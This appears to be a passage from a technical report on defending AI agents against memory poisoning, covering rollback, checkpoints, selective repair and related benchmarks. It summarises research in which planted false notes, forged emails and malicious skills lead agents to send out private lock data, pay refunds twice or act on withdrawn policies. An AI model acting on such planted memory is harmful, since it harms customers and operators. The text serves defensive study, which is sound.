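Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks arise far more often than the attacks it stops. SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions was 85% with it and 90% without it. Sharma ran 80 such trials across four settings, so the difference is probably a single question out of 20.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of the defences more carefully. Without any attacks, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. He ran each defence three times.

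| Defence | What it does | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Added tokens | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Searches each message for known attack phrases | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | Blocks messages that don't come from the user | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each message before the agent saves anything | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
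| Filter at retrieval | A model judges each retrieved memory | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking a single message changed what the agent saved afterwards, and accuracy in one conversation differed by up to nine points even when a defence had blocked nothing.

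An earlier version of the study reported that the filter at retrieval lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agents with and without the filter ran on different models. Bhowmik later found that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 points of the drop, and the remaining 1.5 could be due to chance.

Accuracy scores don't capture all the harm the filter did. It withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. An independent reviewer examined 50 of the removals, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and only two were justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, although the agent's answer went from right to wrong in only three of these. The filter was given each memory without the question or the message the memory came from, so a filter with more context might make fewer mistakes.

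The provenance check had no drawbacks in the test because every message came from the user, so it had nothing to block. The result therefore doesn't show what drawbacks origin labels would have for a refund agent that works mainly from customers' emails. For that agent, the main drawback would probably be the staff time needed to confirm refunds. A badly chosen filter can also have far worse effects. Gao and colleagues tested one that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 94% to 61%.

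### Session isolation

The strictest write check rejects every write to long-term memory. Session isolation does this, so every session starts from the approved state. The inductive argument then has to cover only the changes within one session, and a false note cannot reach the next session through the agent's memory.

Checking information before it is stored removes a threat that is hard to see from inside a session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a false memory looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so neither session contains evidence of the whole attack. A delay between the two does little to weaken the attack. In Louck's tests on undefended agents, such attacks succeeded 51% to 61% of the time, whether zero or eight other sessions came between planting the memory and using it.

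Isolation doesn't protect the current session. If a customer's email misleads the refund agent, the agent can still pay an improper refund before the session ends. Compaction can also remove an instruction from a long session.

The drawback is that the agent loses everything it would have learned from earlier sessions. A customer has to explain again that she prefers store credit, and the agent repeats the mistakes it made last week. The shop can reduce this loss by keeping a few fixed fields, such as each customer's preferred form of refund, and clearing the rest. It could also keep a separate memory for each customer instead of each session. A false note could then persist, but it would affect only that customer's orders.

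Clearing the agent's state does not undo its actions in other systems, such as paying refunds or sending emails. A login token may also still work after the session that created it ends. If the agent wrote "full refund approved" in the comment field of an order, the next session will start with an empty memory but will read the comment when it looks up the order. The order database then serves as long-term memory without a write check. To prevent this, the shop would have to apply the check it uses for long-term memory to everything the agent writes to its business systems, or ensure that later sessions never treat such comments as approval.

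## Checkpoints and rollback

If a false note gets past the write check, the shop may want to restore an earlier version of the agent's memory. A checkpoint is a saved copy of selected parts of an agent's state, and a rollback restores that copy. The recovery boundary is the set of components the checkpoint covers. A rollback does not restore anything outside the boundary, so it can leave the false note in place or leave the agent with a mix of old and new information.

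### What current systems save

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by recovery boundary, or how much state a checkpoint covers. Framework checkpoints cover the state of the software that runs the agent's workflow, and workspace checkpoints cover the files the agent is working on. The widest boundary covers a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and running programs.

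The researchers studied five systems in detail. LangGraph and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. E2B provides virtual machines where agents can run programs.

| System | What a checkpoint saves | When | What a rollback restores | Is long-term memory included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After every step of the workflow | The saved workflow; later steps run again | Only if the developer keeps it in the workflow's state |
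| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After every completed task, by default | The saved workflow; completed tasks don't run again | Yes, if CrewAI manages it |
| Hermes | Project files | Before the agent changes files or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive | The files, and the conversation as it was one turn earlier | Only if it consists of project files |
| Cline | Project files, each copy linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | The files, the task history or both | Only if it consists of project files |
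| E2B | Files and running programs | When the developer's software requests it | A new virtual machine with the same contents | Only if it is stored inside the virtual machine |

The last column follows from what each system saves. If the refund agent keeps its notes in a separate database, the false note would still be there after a rollback with any of the five systems. The "memory" in E2B's checkpoints is the working memory of running programs, not the agent's notes.

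Default settings can further limit what a rollback restores. Hermes leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes, which a database of notes could easily exceed, and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. *Planarian* (2026), a more recent system, checkpoints a container, which is an isolated set of files and programs that shares the host computer's operating system. A database on another computer would be outside that checkpoint too.

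### SafeHarness

The system in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves checkpoints at regular intervals that include the agent's stored memory as well as the files and the length of the agent's history. If a judge model concludes that injected text caused a dangerous tool call, the system restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's privileges by one level. Rollback is one of four layers of defence. The other three filter incoming text, check each proposed tool call and limit the tools the agent may use.

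The first reduction in privileges stops the agent from using tools that destroy data. The second removes network access, the third stops the agent from running programs, and the fourth limits it to reading. The software restores one level after several safe actions in a row, for example five. Lowering privileges is useful because a rollback doesn't remove the source of the attack. If a forged notice is still in the mailbox, the restored refund agent may read it again and save the same false note.

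The SafeHarness evaluation ran 200 tasks in a simulated environment, each without an attack and under five kinds of attack. The table gives the results under attack for agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode. The "prompt" columns show the effect of adding only a safety policy to the agent's instructions.

| Agent | Successful attacks: no defence | Prompt | SafeHarness | Tasks completed safely: no defence | Prompt | SafeHarness |
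|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 45.6% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 48.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent that learns skills | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.9% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness stopped the most attacks in every case, but for the single agent, the safety policy alone achieved nearly half of the reduction. The agent with a critic completed slightly more tasks safely with only the policy than with SafeHarness, partly because SafeHarness blocked so many of its actions. These results combine all four layers, so they don't show how much the rollback contributed.

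Attacks on memory remained a serious problem under SafeHarness. The agent that learns skills still behaved unsafely in 56% of cases when the researchers planted a false conversation history.

Restoring the latest checkpoint works only if the software detects the attack before it saves the next checkpoint. Suppose the refund agent saves a false note at step 3, the software saves a checkpoint at step 5, and the judge detects the attack at step 8. The rollback then restores the false note. If the note has no effect on the next few actions, the agent will also regain its privileges while the note is still in memory.

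### States that never occurred together

Wu, Li and colleagues use a formal model to describe what a rollback produces. An agent system has several components, such as the conversation, the task list, the notes and the files, and each changes at its own pace. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the state of component *i* at time *t*. Let *W*(*t*) be the state of the outside world, including payment services, mailboxes and other people's databases. A checkpoint at time *c* covers a subset *K* of the components. After a rollback at a later time *r*, the agent resumes from

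*X* = ( *s*ᵢ(*c*) for every *i* in *K*; *ρ*ⱼ for every *j* not in *K*; *W*(*r*) )

Here *ρ*ⱼ is the state of component *j* after the rollback. It may contain newer information than the checkpoint if the component kept running, or older information if it restarted. The outside world is never part of *K*, so even restoring a checkpoint of the whole machine puts an agent from time *c* in a world from time *r*.

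Wu, Li and colleagues require a safe rollback to preserve "execution continuity", which means that the security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects must be consistent with some valid run in which no rollback occurred. A rollback can violate this by producing a combination of states that no such run could contain. It can also produce an acceptable state but allow a next step that no such run would permit, such as using one approval for two payments.

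The inductive argument that a validated property still holds after approval covers only states the agent has passed through, and *X* may not be one of them. Operators therefore have to show that a rollback preserves the property, just as they must for any other permitted change.

#### The surviving scan result

Suppose a coding agent has to remove malicious code from a program before releasing it. A checkpoint covers only the program's files, and the agent's record of its work is stored elsewhere.

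| Event | Files | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| The software saves a checkpoint | Infected | No scan |
| The agent removes the malicious code | Clean | No scan |
| A scanner examines the files and finds nothing | Clean | "Scan passed" |
| After an unrelated error, the user rolls back the files | Infected | "Scan passed" |

The scanner worked correctly, the checkpoint is intact and nobody has forged the result. But the result now appears to apply to files in a state the scanner never examined, so the agent may release the infected program without another scan.

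One solution is to store a hash of the scanned files with the scan result. The software would compute the hash again before the release and find a mismatch if the files had changed. A manager's approval of a refund should likewise identify the order, the amount and the customer. If the approval is recorded only for "the refund", a rollback could attach it to a different refund.

In controlled tests, Wu, Li and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit unsafe rollbacks to make agents release malware, forward private mail or pay an invoice twice.

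### Five ways a rollback can fail

The researchers identify five failure conditions. The examples apply them to the refund agent.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal coverage | The checkpoint omits a component that the agent needs | The restored task list records that the agent has noted a customer's preference for store credit, but a crash has erased the note |
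| Inconsistent checkpoint | The checkpoint includes the components, but from different moments | The software copies the notes at 10:00 and the task list at 10:05, so a task appears complete although its result is missing |
| External mismatch | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent sends its weekly report to an employee who has left |
| Unbound replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, while an earlier decision remains in force | A manager approves a reply to a customer, and after the rollback the agent writes a different reply and sends it under the same approval |
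| Unrecorded external effect | The rollback erases the record of an action but not the action itself | The agent pays a refund, forgets it and pays again |

Unbound replay can also weaken a randomized check. Suppose a shop tests each software update on a random sample of cases, and a sample reveals a certain fault 80% of the time. If a rollback erases each failed result and the agent tries again with a new sample, the chance that the fault gets through at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To prevent this, the system would have to keep the failed result or reuse the same sample after the rollback.

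#### How often the failures occurred

Wu, Li and colleagues measured how common these conditions are using 347 benchmark traces, mostly of work in a computer terminal, with some of database queries and simulated household tasks. They ran the tasks on all five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. For each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the relevant later steps. The table shows the share of each system's 347 executions in which they confirmed each failure.

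| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B had no failures of internal coverage or consistency because it saves files and running programs together. LangGraph and CrewAI often failed on coverage because they don't save files. Hermes and Cline had high rates of inconsistency because they save files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation.

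The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, so the percentages might include many failures that only produce a broken program, not a security breach. They turned 30 of the findings into attacks, and all 30 succeeded, but they assumed that the user had installed a malicious set of instructions.

Wu, Li and colleagues also warn against treating the table as a security ranking, since the systems save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI had no external mismatches because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything external.

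The rate of unrecorded effects was low because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. The refund agent makes payments every day, so the last column probably understates its risk.

### Making a rollback safer

#### Saving related components together

A checkpoint should include all the components that depend on one another, as they were at the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for files and running programs. It saves both between the agent's actions, while neither is changing, and the checkpoint can be used only once both parts are complete. During a rollback, the agent can't continue until DeltaBox has restored both.

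The shop could treat the refund agent's notes, task list and approval records in the same way. If they are in separate databases, the software could give all copies from one checkpoint the same number and block any restore that mixes copies with different numbers.

#### Checking facts and permissions again

Joint checkpoints don't help with changes outside the boundary. Before the restored agent acts, software should check whether its approvals, permissions and important facts are still current. The controller Bhadane and colleagues designed to cancel lapsed approvals could do part of this, as long as a rollback doesn't also restore an old copy of the controller's log.

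Precise records make these checks easier. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on the circumstances, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). The refund agent's note that a customer "can still return the parcel" changes meaning if the software restores it a month later. Writing "the customer can return the parcel until 14 March" avoids this problem.

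#### Preventing repeated payments

If an agent pays a refund and crashes before recording it, the restored agent will find no record of the payment and may pay again. Recording the payment first doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps would leave a record of a payment that never happened.

Wu, Li and colleagues tested 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, both with the action before its record and with the record first. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the record came first. Such interruptions may be rare in normal use, but changing the order did not prevent these errors when they occurred.

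A better solution is to give each refund a unique identifier. The software creates the identifier, saves it in a checkpoint, and then sends it with the payment request. If the restored agent sends the request again, the payment service recognises the identifier and returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment. The software must save the identifier before sending the request. Otherwise, the restored agent would create a new one, and the service would treat the repeated request as a new refund.

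If a service doesn't accept such identifiers, the shop can keep its own log of external actions outside the recovery boundary, so that a rollback can't erase it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites ACRFence, a system that records irreversible actions and consults the record when it restores an agent. A log can't remove all uncertainty, because the agent may crash after paying but before writing the entry. Somebody then has to ask the payment service whether the payment went through.

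#### Compensating for effects that remain

A compensating action offsets an earlier action that a rollback can't reverse. If the refund agent has paid twice, the shop can ask the customer to return the second payment or deduct it from her store credit. This may not restore the original situation, since she may have spent the money or closed her account. If an email reveals another customer's address, the shop can apologise and warn the person affected, but the recipient will still have seen the address.

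Dong and colleagues also mention deferred outputs, where the software holds back an action before it takes effect. The shop could queue refunds for an hour and cancel them if it had to roll back the agent during that time. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the shop would have fewer payments to recover.

#### Saving a checkpoint before each commitment

The shop could save a checkpoint just before every refund or other action with lasting effects. If the agent made a mistake, the shop would have a record of the agent's memory at the time and could return to that point without losing earlier work. Hermes does something similar before it changes files. However, a checkpoint saved just before a bad payment may contain the false note that caused the payment, so the shop shouldn't assume the checkpoint is free of errors.

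A rollback may also be the wrong response. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists it as one of six ways to intervene in an agent's work, along with pausing the agent, referring the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action and deferring it. Deferring a doubtful refund is usually better than rolling it back, because no money has left the account. Tallam tested the core of the software that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with live agents.

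### The cost of frequent checkpoints

Saving an entire sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs programs, can be slow. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 agents shared one host computer. Most of the delay came from saving the working memory of running programs. Copying the files took at most 22 milliseconds, while 64 simultaneous one-gigabyte copies of working memory took 47 seconds.

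Saving less reduced overhead, but the agents often couldn't recover. The researchers took 50 terminal tasks that an agent had completed and interrupted each at a random point. When they restored only the conversation, the agent completed 28% of the tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this to 34%. Restarting from the beginning preserved the agent's success but increased the median time by 55%.

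Crab reduces the overhead of checkpointing by saving only what later turns will need. It tracks which files and programs change during a turn, then saves the files, the running programs, both or neither. A tool's name doesn't show what needs saving, because 60% of the tool calls were general commands that could do almost anything. More than 75% of turns changed nothing the agent would need for recovery. Crab also does much of the saving while the agent waits for the model's next response. In the tests, agents recovered correctly every time, and the work took at most 1.9% longer than an uninterrupted run.

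DeltaBox reduces the overhead of each checkpoint by saving only the changes since the last one. On average, a step changed 12% of the programs' working memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current version and writes later changes to a new layer. A rollback switches back to the frozen version. For running programs, it keeps a paused copy that it can quickly duplicate.

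| System | Average time for a checkpoint | Average time for a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own computers | 1,072 milliseconds | 425 milliseconds |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 milliseconds | 1.9 milliseconds |

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and return to earlier ones, and for training models on such work. The refund agent would need a rollback far less often. If the shop only wants to save a few thousand short notes, even a simple copy would be quick, and deciding which copy to restore would be harder than making one.

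### Choosing a checkpoint

Neither Crab nor DeltaBox checks whether a checkpoint contains a false note, so restoring a complete, consistent checkpoint that is only a second old can still reproduce the fault.

Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint of the refund agent's memory once a week, and the agent adds 200 notes a day. Three days after a checkpoint, a forged email leads the agent to save a false note. The shop discovers the false note three weeks later.

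| Day | Event | Notes added since day 0 | Is the false note in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checkpoint A | 0 | No |
| 3 | The agent saves the false note | 600 | Yes |
| 7 | Checkpoint B | 1,400 | Yes |
| 14 | Checkpoint C | 2,800 | Yes |
| 21 | Checkpoint D | 4,200 | Yes |
| 24 | Discovery | 4,800 | Yes |

If the shop restored the latest checkpoint, it would lose 600 recent notes and keep the false one. Checkpoint A is the only clean one of the four, but restoring it would remove all 4,800 notes. If the false note had led the agent to write 12 others, 13 notes would be bad and 4,787 good, so the shop would lose about 368 good notes for each bad one.

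More generally, let *v* be the number of notes the agent adds each day, *D* the delay before discovery in days, and *T* the number of days between checkpoints. If the false note is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checkpoints, the last clean copy is on average *T*/2 days older than the note. The average loss is therefore

notes lost = *v* × (*D* + *T*/2)

With 200 notes a day, this gives:

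| Time between checkpoints | Discovery after three weeks | Discovery after one day |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,900 notes | 900 notes |
| One day | 4,300 notes | 300 notes |
| One hour | About 4,200 notes | About 200 notes |

For the refund agent, saving checkpoints hourly instead of weekly preserves about 700 notes, while discovering the fault after a day instead of three weeks preserves 4,000. Better monitoring therefore helps this agent more than saving checkpoints more often.

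The shop also has to keep its checkpoints long enough to cover a three-week delay, which takes four weekly copies or just over 500 hourly ones. If it kept only the latest 20 copies, as Hermes does by default, hourly checkpoints would go back less than a day, and every remaining copy would contain the false note.

#### Finding the last clean copy

If the shop knows when the agent saved the false note, it can rule out every later checkpoint. But the agent may have saved another false note earlier, perhaps from the same sender. Before restoring an earlier checkpoint, the shop should search it for other notes from that sender.

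If the shop knows only that the agent's behaviour has changed, it can load old checkpoints into an isolated copy of the agent and repeat the approval tests. With 24 daily checkpoints, it could start in the middle, then test an earlier checkpoint if that one failed or a later one if it passed. Each result would rule out about half of the remaining checkpoints, so five rounds would be enough.

A contaminated copy can pass the tests. In the earlier example of 200 tests, the drifted agent went undetected about 6% of the time. If all five copies in the search were contaminated, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.938⁵, or about 27%. The shop could reduce this risk by running more tests on the chosen copy before using it. But if no test covers the subject of the false note, every copy may pass.

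The shop has the strongest evidence that the agent works properly with the memory in its approval baseline, because that is the memory it had when it passed its original tests. Those tests may still have missed a fault. Restoring the baseline also discards everything the agent has learned since approval, which could include a year of customers' preferences.

Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back information the shop has since corrected or deleted, such as the previous return period or the records of a customer who asked the shop to erase them. Before the agent resumes, the shop has to reapply those changes and block the source of the false note.

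## Removing bad memories and what was derived from them

In the weekly checkpoint example, the shop would lose 4,800 notes by restoring the last clean copy, although only 13 of them were bad. Selective repair would remove the false note and the 12 that the agent derived from it, and keep the other 4,787. If every remaining checkpoint contains the false note, selective repair may be the only way to keep what the agent has learned.

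The shop first has to find those 12 notes. *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a proposal for helping agents recover from an attack, describes how an agent can read an attacker's file in one session and turn it into lasting memories, reusable records of past work, and running summaries. The proposal assumes that somebody has already identified the suspicious items and includes no detector, so the shop would still depend on its monitoring to find the first false note.

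### One false note and its descendants

Suppose the false note is "Orders from the autumn catalogue have approval for refunds of any size". A derivation graph shows what the agent made from this note. Each stored item is a point, with an arrow to every item the agent made using it. The note's descendants are all the items that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

| Item | Sources | What the shop should do |
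|---|---|---|
| False note | An attacker's email | Delete the note, and keep the email as evidence where the agent can't read it |
| Skill that pays autumn-catalogue refunds without looking for an approval | The false note | Delete |
| Weekly summary of refund rules | The false note and a true note on the 14-day return period | Recompute from the true note |
| Saved answer to a common question about refunds | The weekly summary | Recompute from the new summary |
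| Copy of the summary in another agent's memory | The weekly summary | Replace with the new summary |
| Record of a 500-euro refund | The payment service | Keep, and mark the refund as improper |
| Note that the same customer prefers store credit | The customer | Keep |

The shop starts with the false note and handles each item derived from it after that item's sources. It deletes any item with no sound sources left and recomputes the others from the sound sources that remain. It deals with the old summary before any answer based on it, because an answer recomputed from that summary would bring the false approval back. The shop keeps the payment record even though the false note caused the refund, because the record is accurate and the shop needs it to recover the money.

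Deciding which arrows to draw is harder than following them. When the agent writes a note, its context may contain ten older ones, and the software can't determine which of them the agent used. Linking the new note to all ten is safe but marks many sound notes as suspect. In the checkpoint example, the agent saved 4,200 notes in the three weeks after the false one. If the false note was in the context for 5% of them, the graph would list 210 possible descendants, of which 12 were bad. One person could read those 210 notes in a day, which is still far better than losing 4,800 notes. Linking only to the notes that the agent cites would give a shorter list but could miss some of the 12.

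### When deleting the original is enough

Deleting a bad memory works well if the agent hasn't yet built on it. Gao and colleagues deleted the planted notes from the agent's store, let the agent search its memory again and repeated the request. At each of three levels of difficulty, more than 90% of the previously harmful responses became clean. The test covers only the planted notes, so it gives little information about an agent that has had weeks to make summaries and skills from them.

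In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues cite two studies of that later stage. In SkillJack, attackers planted records of past tasks, which the agents' software turned into skills. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. The skills were also harder to detect. In one system, safety checks detected 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

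EVOMAL planted eight malicious skills, and agents reproduced the malicious pattern in skills they wrote themselves, creating 31 to 64 new malicious skills over 153 programming tasks, depending on the model. Deleting only the original eight would have left all the new ones in place.

### PurgeBench

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for storing, retrieving and deleting memories, so that an agent can switch between memory products. It uses PurgeBench, a benchmark by the same author, to test whether an operator can clean a memory store after an attack. PurgeBench plants 30 bad entries of five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural (instructions for doing a task) and entangled. An entangled entry is a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source.

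The score combines eradication *E* (how much of the bad material the procedure removed), retained utility *U* (how much useful memory survived) and resistance to re-emergence *R* (how well the bad material stayed away). Each runs from 0 to 1:

score = (2 × *E* × *U*) / (*E* + *U*) × *R*

The first part is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*. With *E* = 0.9, *U* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.8, it is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72, and the score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. A procedure that wiped the whole store would remove everything bad and keep nothing good, so an ordinary average of *E* and *U* would give it 0.5. The harmonic mean gives 0 both to that procedure and to one that changes nothing.

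On PurgeBench, deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, and removed the direct, laundered, dormant and procedural entries. Content detectors from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. They detect known attack phrases and leaked secrets, but PurgeBench uses plausible falsehoods. Munirathinam concludes that provenance and rollback are the effective means of recovery, although he gives no separate score for rollback.

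No automatic procedure removed the entangled entries without destroying the useful facts around them. memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. If the five classes were equally large, a procedure that missed only this one would score at most 0.89.

These results favour memorywire's record of each entry's source, and Munirathinam acknowledges that he evaluated his own tool on his own benchmark. The test also used only thirty entries. The result agrees with Louck's findings on origin labels, but it may not carry over to the refund agent, whose useful notes come mostly from customers. If the shop treated all customers as untrusted and deleted everything they had supplied, it would lose their preferences along with the false note. It would do better to delete what came from one sender and then follow the arrows to what was derived from it.

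### Good memories lost in the repair

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger benchmark that measures both the attack and the repair. It runs each of 310 cases in 24 configurations, combining two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four kinds of memory software and three models. In one case, an attacker plants a rule that the agent may share a home's lock and camera information with an after-sales group without asking. When the homeowner later requests a maintenance summary, the agent sends the information out.

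After each successful planting, the researchers made two copies of the memory. They gave the agent one copy with an ordinary task that might trigger the attack, and the other with a request to repair its memory.

| What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Attack, in all cases** | |
| The agent wrote to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content remained there | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieved it during a later task | 76.1% |
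| The agent let it influence its decision | 53.7% |
| The whole attack succeeded, with the intended harm | 50.3% |
| **Repair, in cases with a poisoned memory** | |
| The agent removed the malicious content | 86.3% |
| The agent kept every required good memory | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

Repairs failed mainly because the agent lost good memories. In 30.2% of the poisoned cases, it removed the malicious content but lost something it should have kept. In another 6.4%, it kept the good memories but left the malicious content in place. An operator who checked only whether the malicious content was gone would have counted 86.3% of the repairs as successes.

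The standard was strict, since losing a single required memory counted as a failure. The task was also harder than the shop's would be, because the repair request was the same in every case and didn't identify the bad memory. The agent had to work out what to remove. A shop that already has a list of bad notes can use ordinary software to delete them by identifier, without asking the agent to judge its own memory.

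The repair success rate varied widely between configurations. With GPT-5.5 and the memory software A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93% of cases and Hermes 24%. A good result for a memory product in one agent therefore gives little assurance about the same product in another. Changing the memory software could also affect repair much more than resistance to attack. When OpenClaw ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing its built-in memory with A-MEM lowered the rate of successful attacks from 59.0% to 56.5% but raised the rate of successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%.

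DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models tested, also judged most of the outcomes, and it agreed with each of two human annotators about 91% of the time. Each case ran only once per configuration, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance. Neither the choice of judge nor the single runs could explain a gap of 69 percentage points.

Repairing skills can also make agents less successful at useful tasks. SafeEvolve, a system described by Chen and colleagues, narrows unsafe skills and retires risky ones. In two configurations, it reduced the success rate of attacks that carried over into fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents' success rate on useful tasks in those sessions fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

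### Withdrawn memories that stay in use

An organization may want to mark a memory as withdrawn instead of deleting it, for instance if an auditor might ask for it. This works only if the memory software treats marked memories as withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems in nine scenarios, each with an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that prohibited it. In some tests the withdrawal was entered directly, and in others the system had to work out from plain text that the new policy replaced the old one.

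| System | When the researchers entered the withdrawal directly | Withdrawals recorded from plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | It marked the old policy but still returned it, ahead of the new one | 4 of 9 |
| mem0 | It withheld the old policy by default, but returned it first after the researchers changed one setting | 0 of 9 |
| langmem and cognee | They deleted the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Its interface doesn't allow this | 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |

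The researchers then tested what agents did with the old policy on Graphiti and on mem0 with the changed setting. Nine models made each decision ten times, for 1,620 trials in total. Both systems returned the old policy in every combination of scenario and model, and the agents took the harmful action in 699 trials (43.1%). In the worst scenario, where the old policy allowed personal data to go to outside vendors, they took it in 94.4% of trials.

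Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked first because their wording tended to be more absolute. The agent received the text of both policies but not the mark, so it couldn't tell which was in force. Telling it to disregard superseded facts therefore lowered the rate only to 37.2%, while filtering out marked records before retrieval lowered it to zero. Origin labels would not have helped, because the old policy was genuine and came from the organisation.

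The 43.1% comes from scenarios designed to make two policies conflict, so it is not an estimate for ordinary work. The rate was 81.0% in the four scenarios without a safety rule in the agent's instructions and 12.9% in the five with one, although the groups also differed in other ways.

#### Decisions based on a withdrawn memory

The filter blocked the old policy but not a decision that an agent had already based on it and saved. In 356 runs on Graphiti, the researchers stored such a decision as a new record. A new agent on a related task then chose the harmful action in 71.6% of runs, and the rate rose to 83.1% by the third such task. When Graphiti's normal process handled the decisions instead, it stored only 12% of them, and the rate on the first task was 7.5%.

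A second agent offered little protection if it used the same memory. When one agent had taken the harmful action, a reviewing agent that answered its own question about the policy made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs (96.3%). The shop therefore shouldn't rely on another agent that can read the same notes to confirm a repair.

The researchers also built a guard that withholds marked records and, when two facts conflict, the older one. It can work even when the memory software has not recorded a withdrawal. However, it sometimes withheld current facts, and it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn records on Zep. An earlier version guessed a record's age from its position in the search results. On one system, it withheld the new policies and kept the old ones, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%.

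### Descendants nobody finds

In their survey, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that operators can measure the completeness of a repair only against the descendants they have discovered. Suppose the false note has 12 descendants, and the shop finds ten and repairs them all. Then

share repaired = (repaired / found) × (found / existing) = (10 / 10) × (10 / 12) ≈ 83%

The shop can calculate only the first fraction, because it doesn't know that there are 12. It could repair everything on its list and wrongly claim that the agent's memory was completely repaired.

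The argument is sound for selective repair, but an operator can remove some descendants without finding them. A rollback to a clean checkpoint removes every later item inside its recovery boundary. The shop can also discard all its saved answers and rebuild all its summaries from checked notes, which would remove any false approval hidden in them. Even if a descendant is missed, a fixed rule would still block refunds above 100 euros that lack a manager's approval, though the agent might still repeat the falsehood to customers.

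The shop can also estimate how many descendants it has missed by searching in two ways. Say that following the arrows finds eight, a text search for the autumn catalogue finds six, and four appear in both lists. The text search found four of the eight items on the other list, or half, so it probably found about half of all the descendants. That suggests a total of about 12:

estimated total = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

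The two searches found ten different items and, by a standard estimate, missed about two more. The estimate assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently of the other. Both searches would probably miss a vague summary with no recorded source, in which case the true number of missed items would be higher.

There is little research on how well any of this works in practice. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of benchmarks, and none directly tested restoring an agent's state or checked that a deletion had removed everything it should.

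### What to report and test before a restart

The shop should isolate the bad items and save the graph before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence of where the bad items spread. Chen and colleagues list what a deletion report should contain, including the places the operator could not check and any traces that remain. A report for the refund agent based on that list, with a few additions, might read as follows.

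| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A false note about the autumn catalogue, saved on day 3 from a forged email |
| Places searched | The refund agent's notes, skills, task list and saved answers; the other agent's memory |
| Places not searched | A courier's copy of the weekly summary |
| Descendants | Ten found: six deleted and four recomputed; about two more may exist |
| Good memories | One note about a customer's delivery address lost, and restored from a checkpoint |
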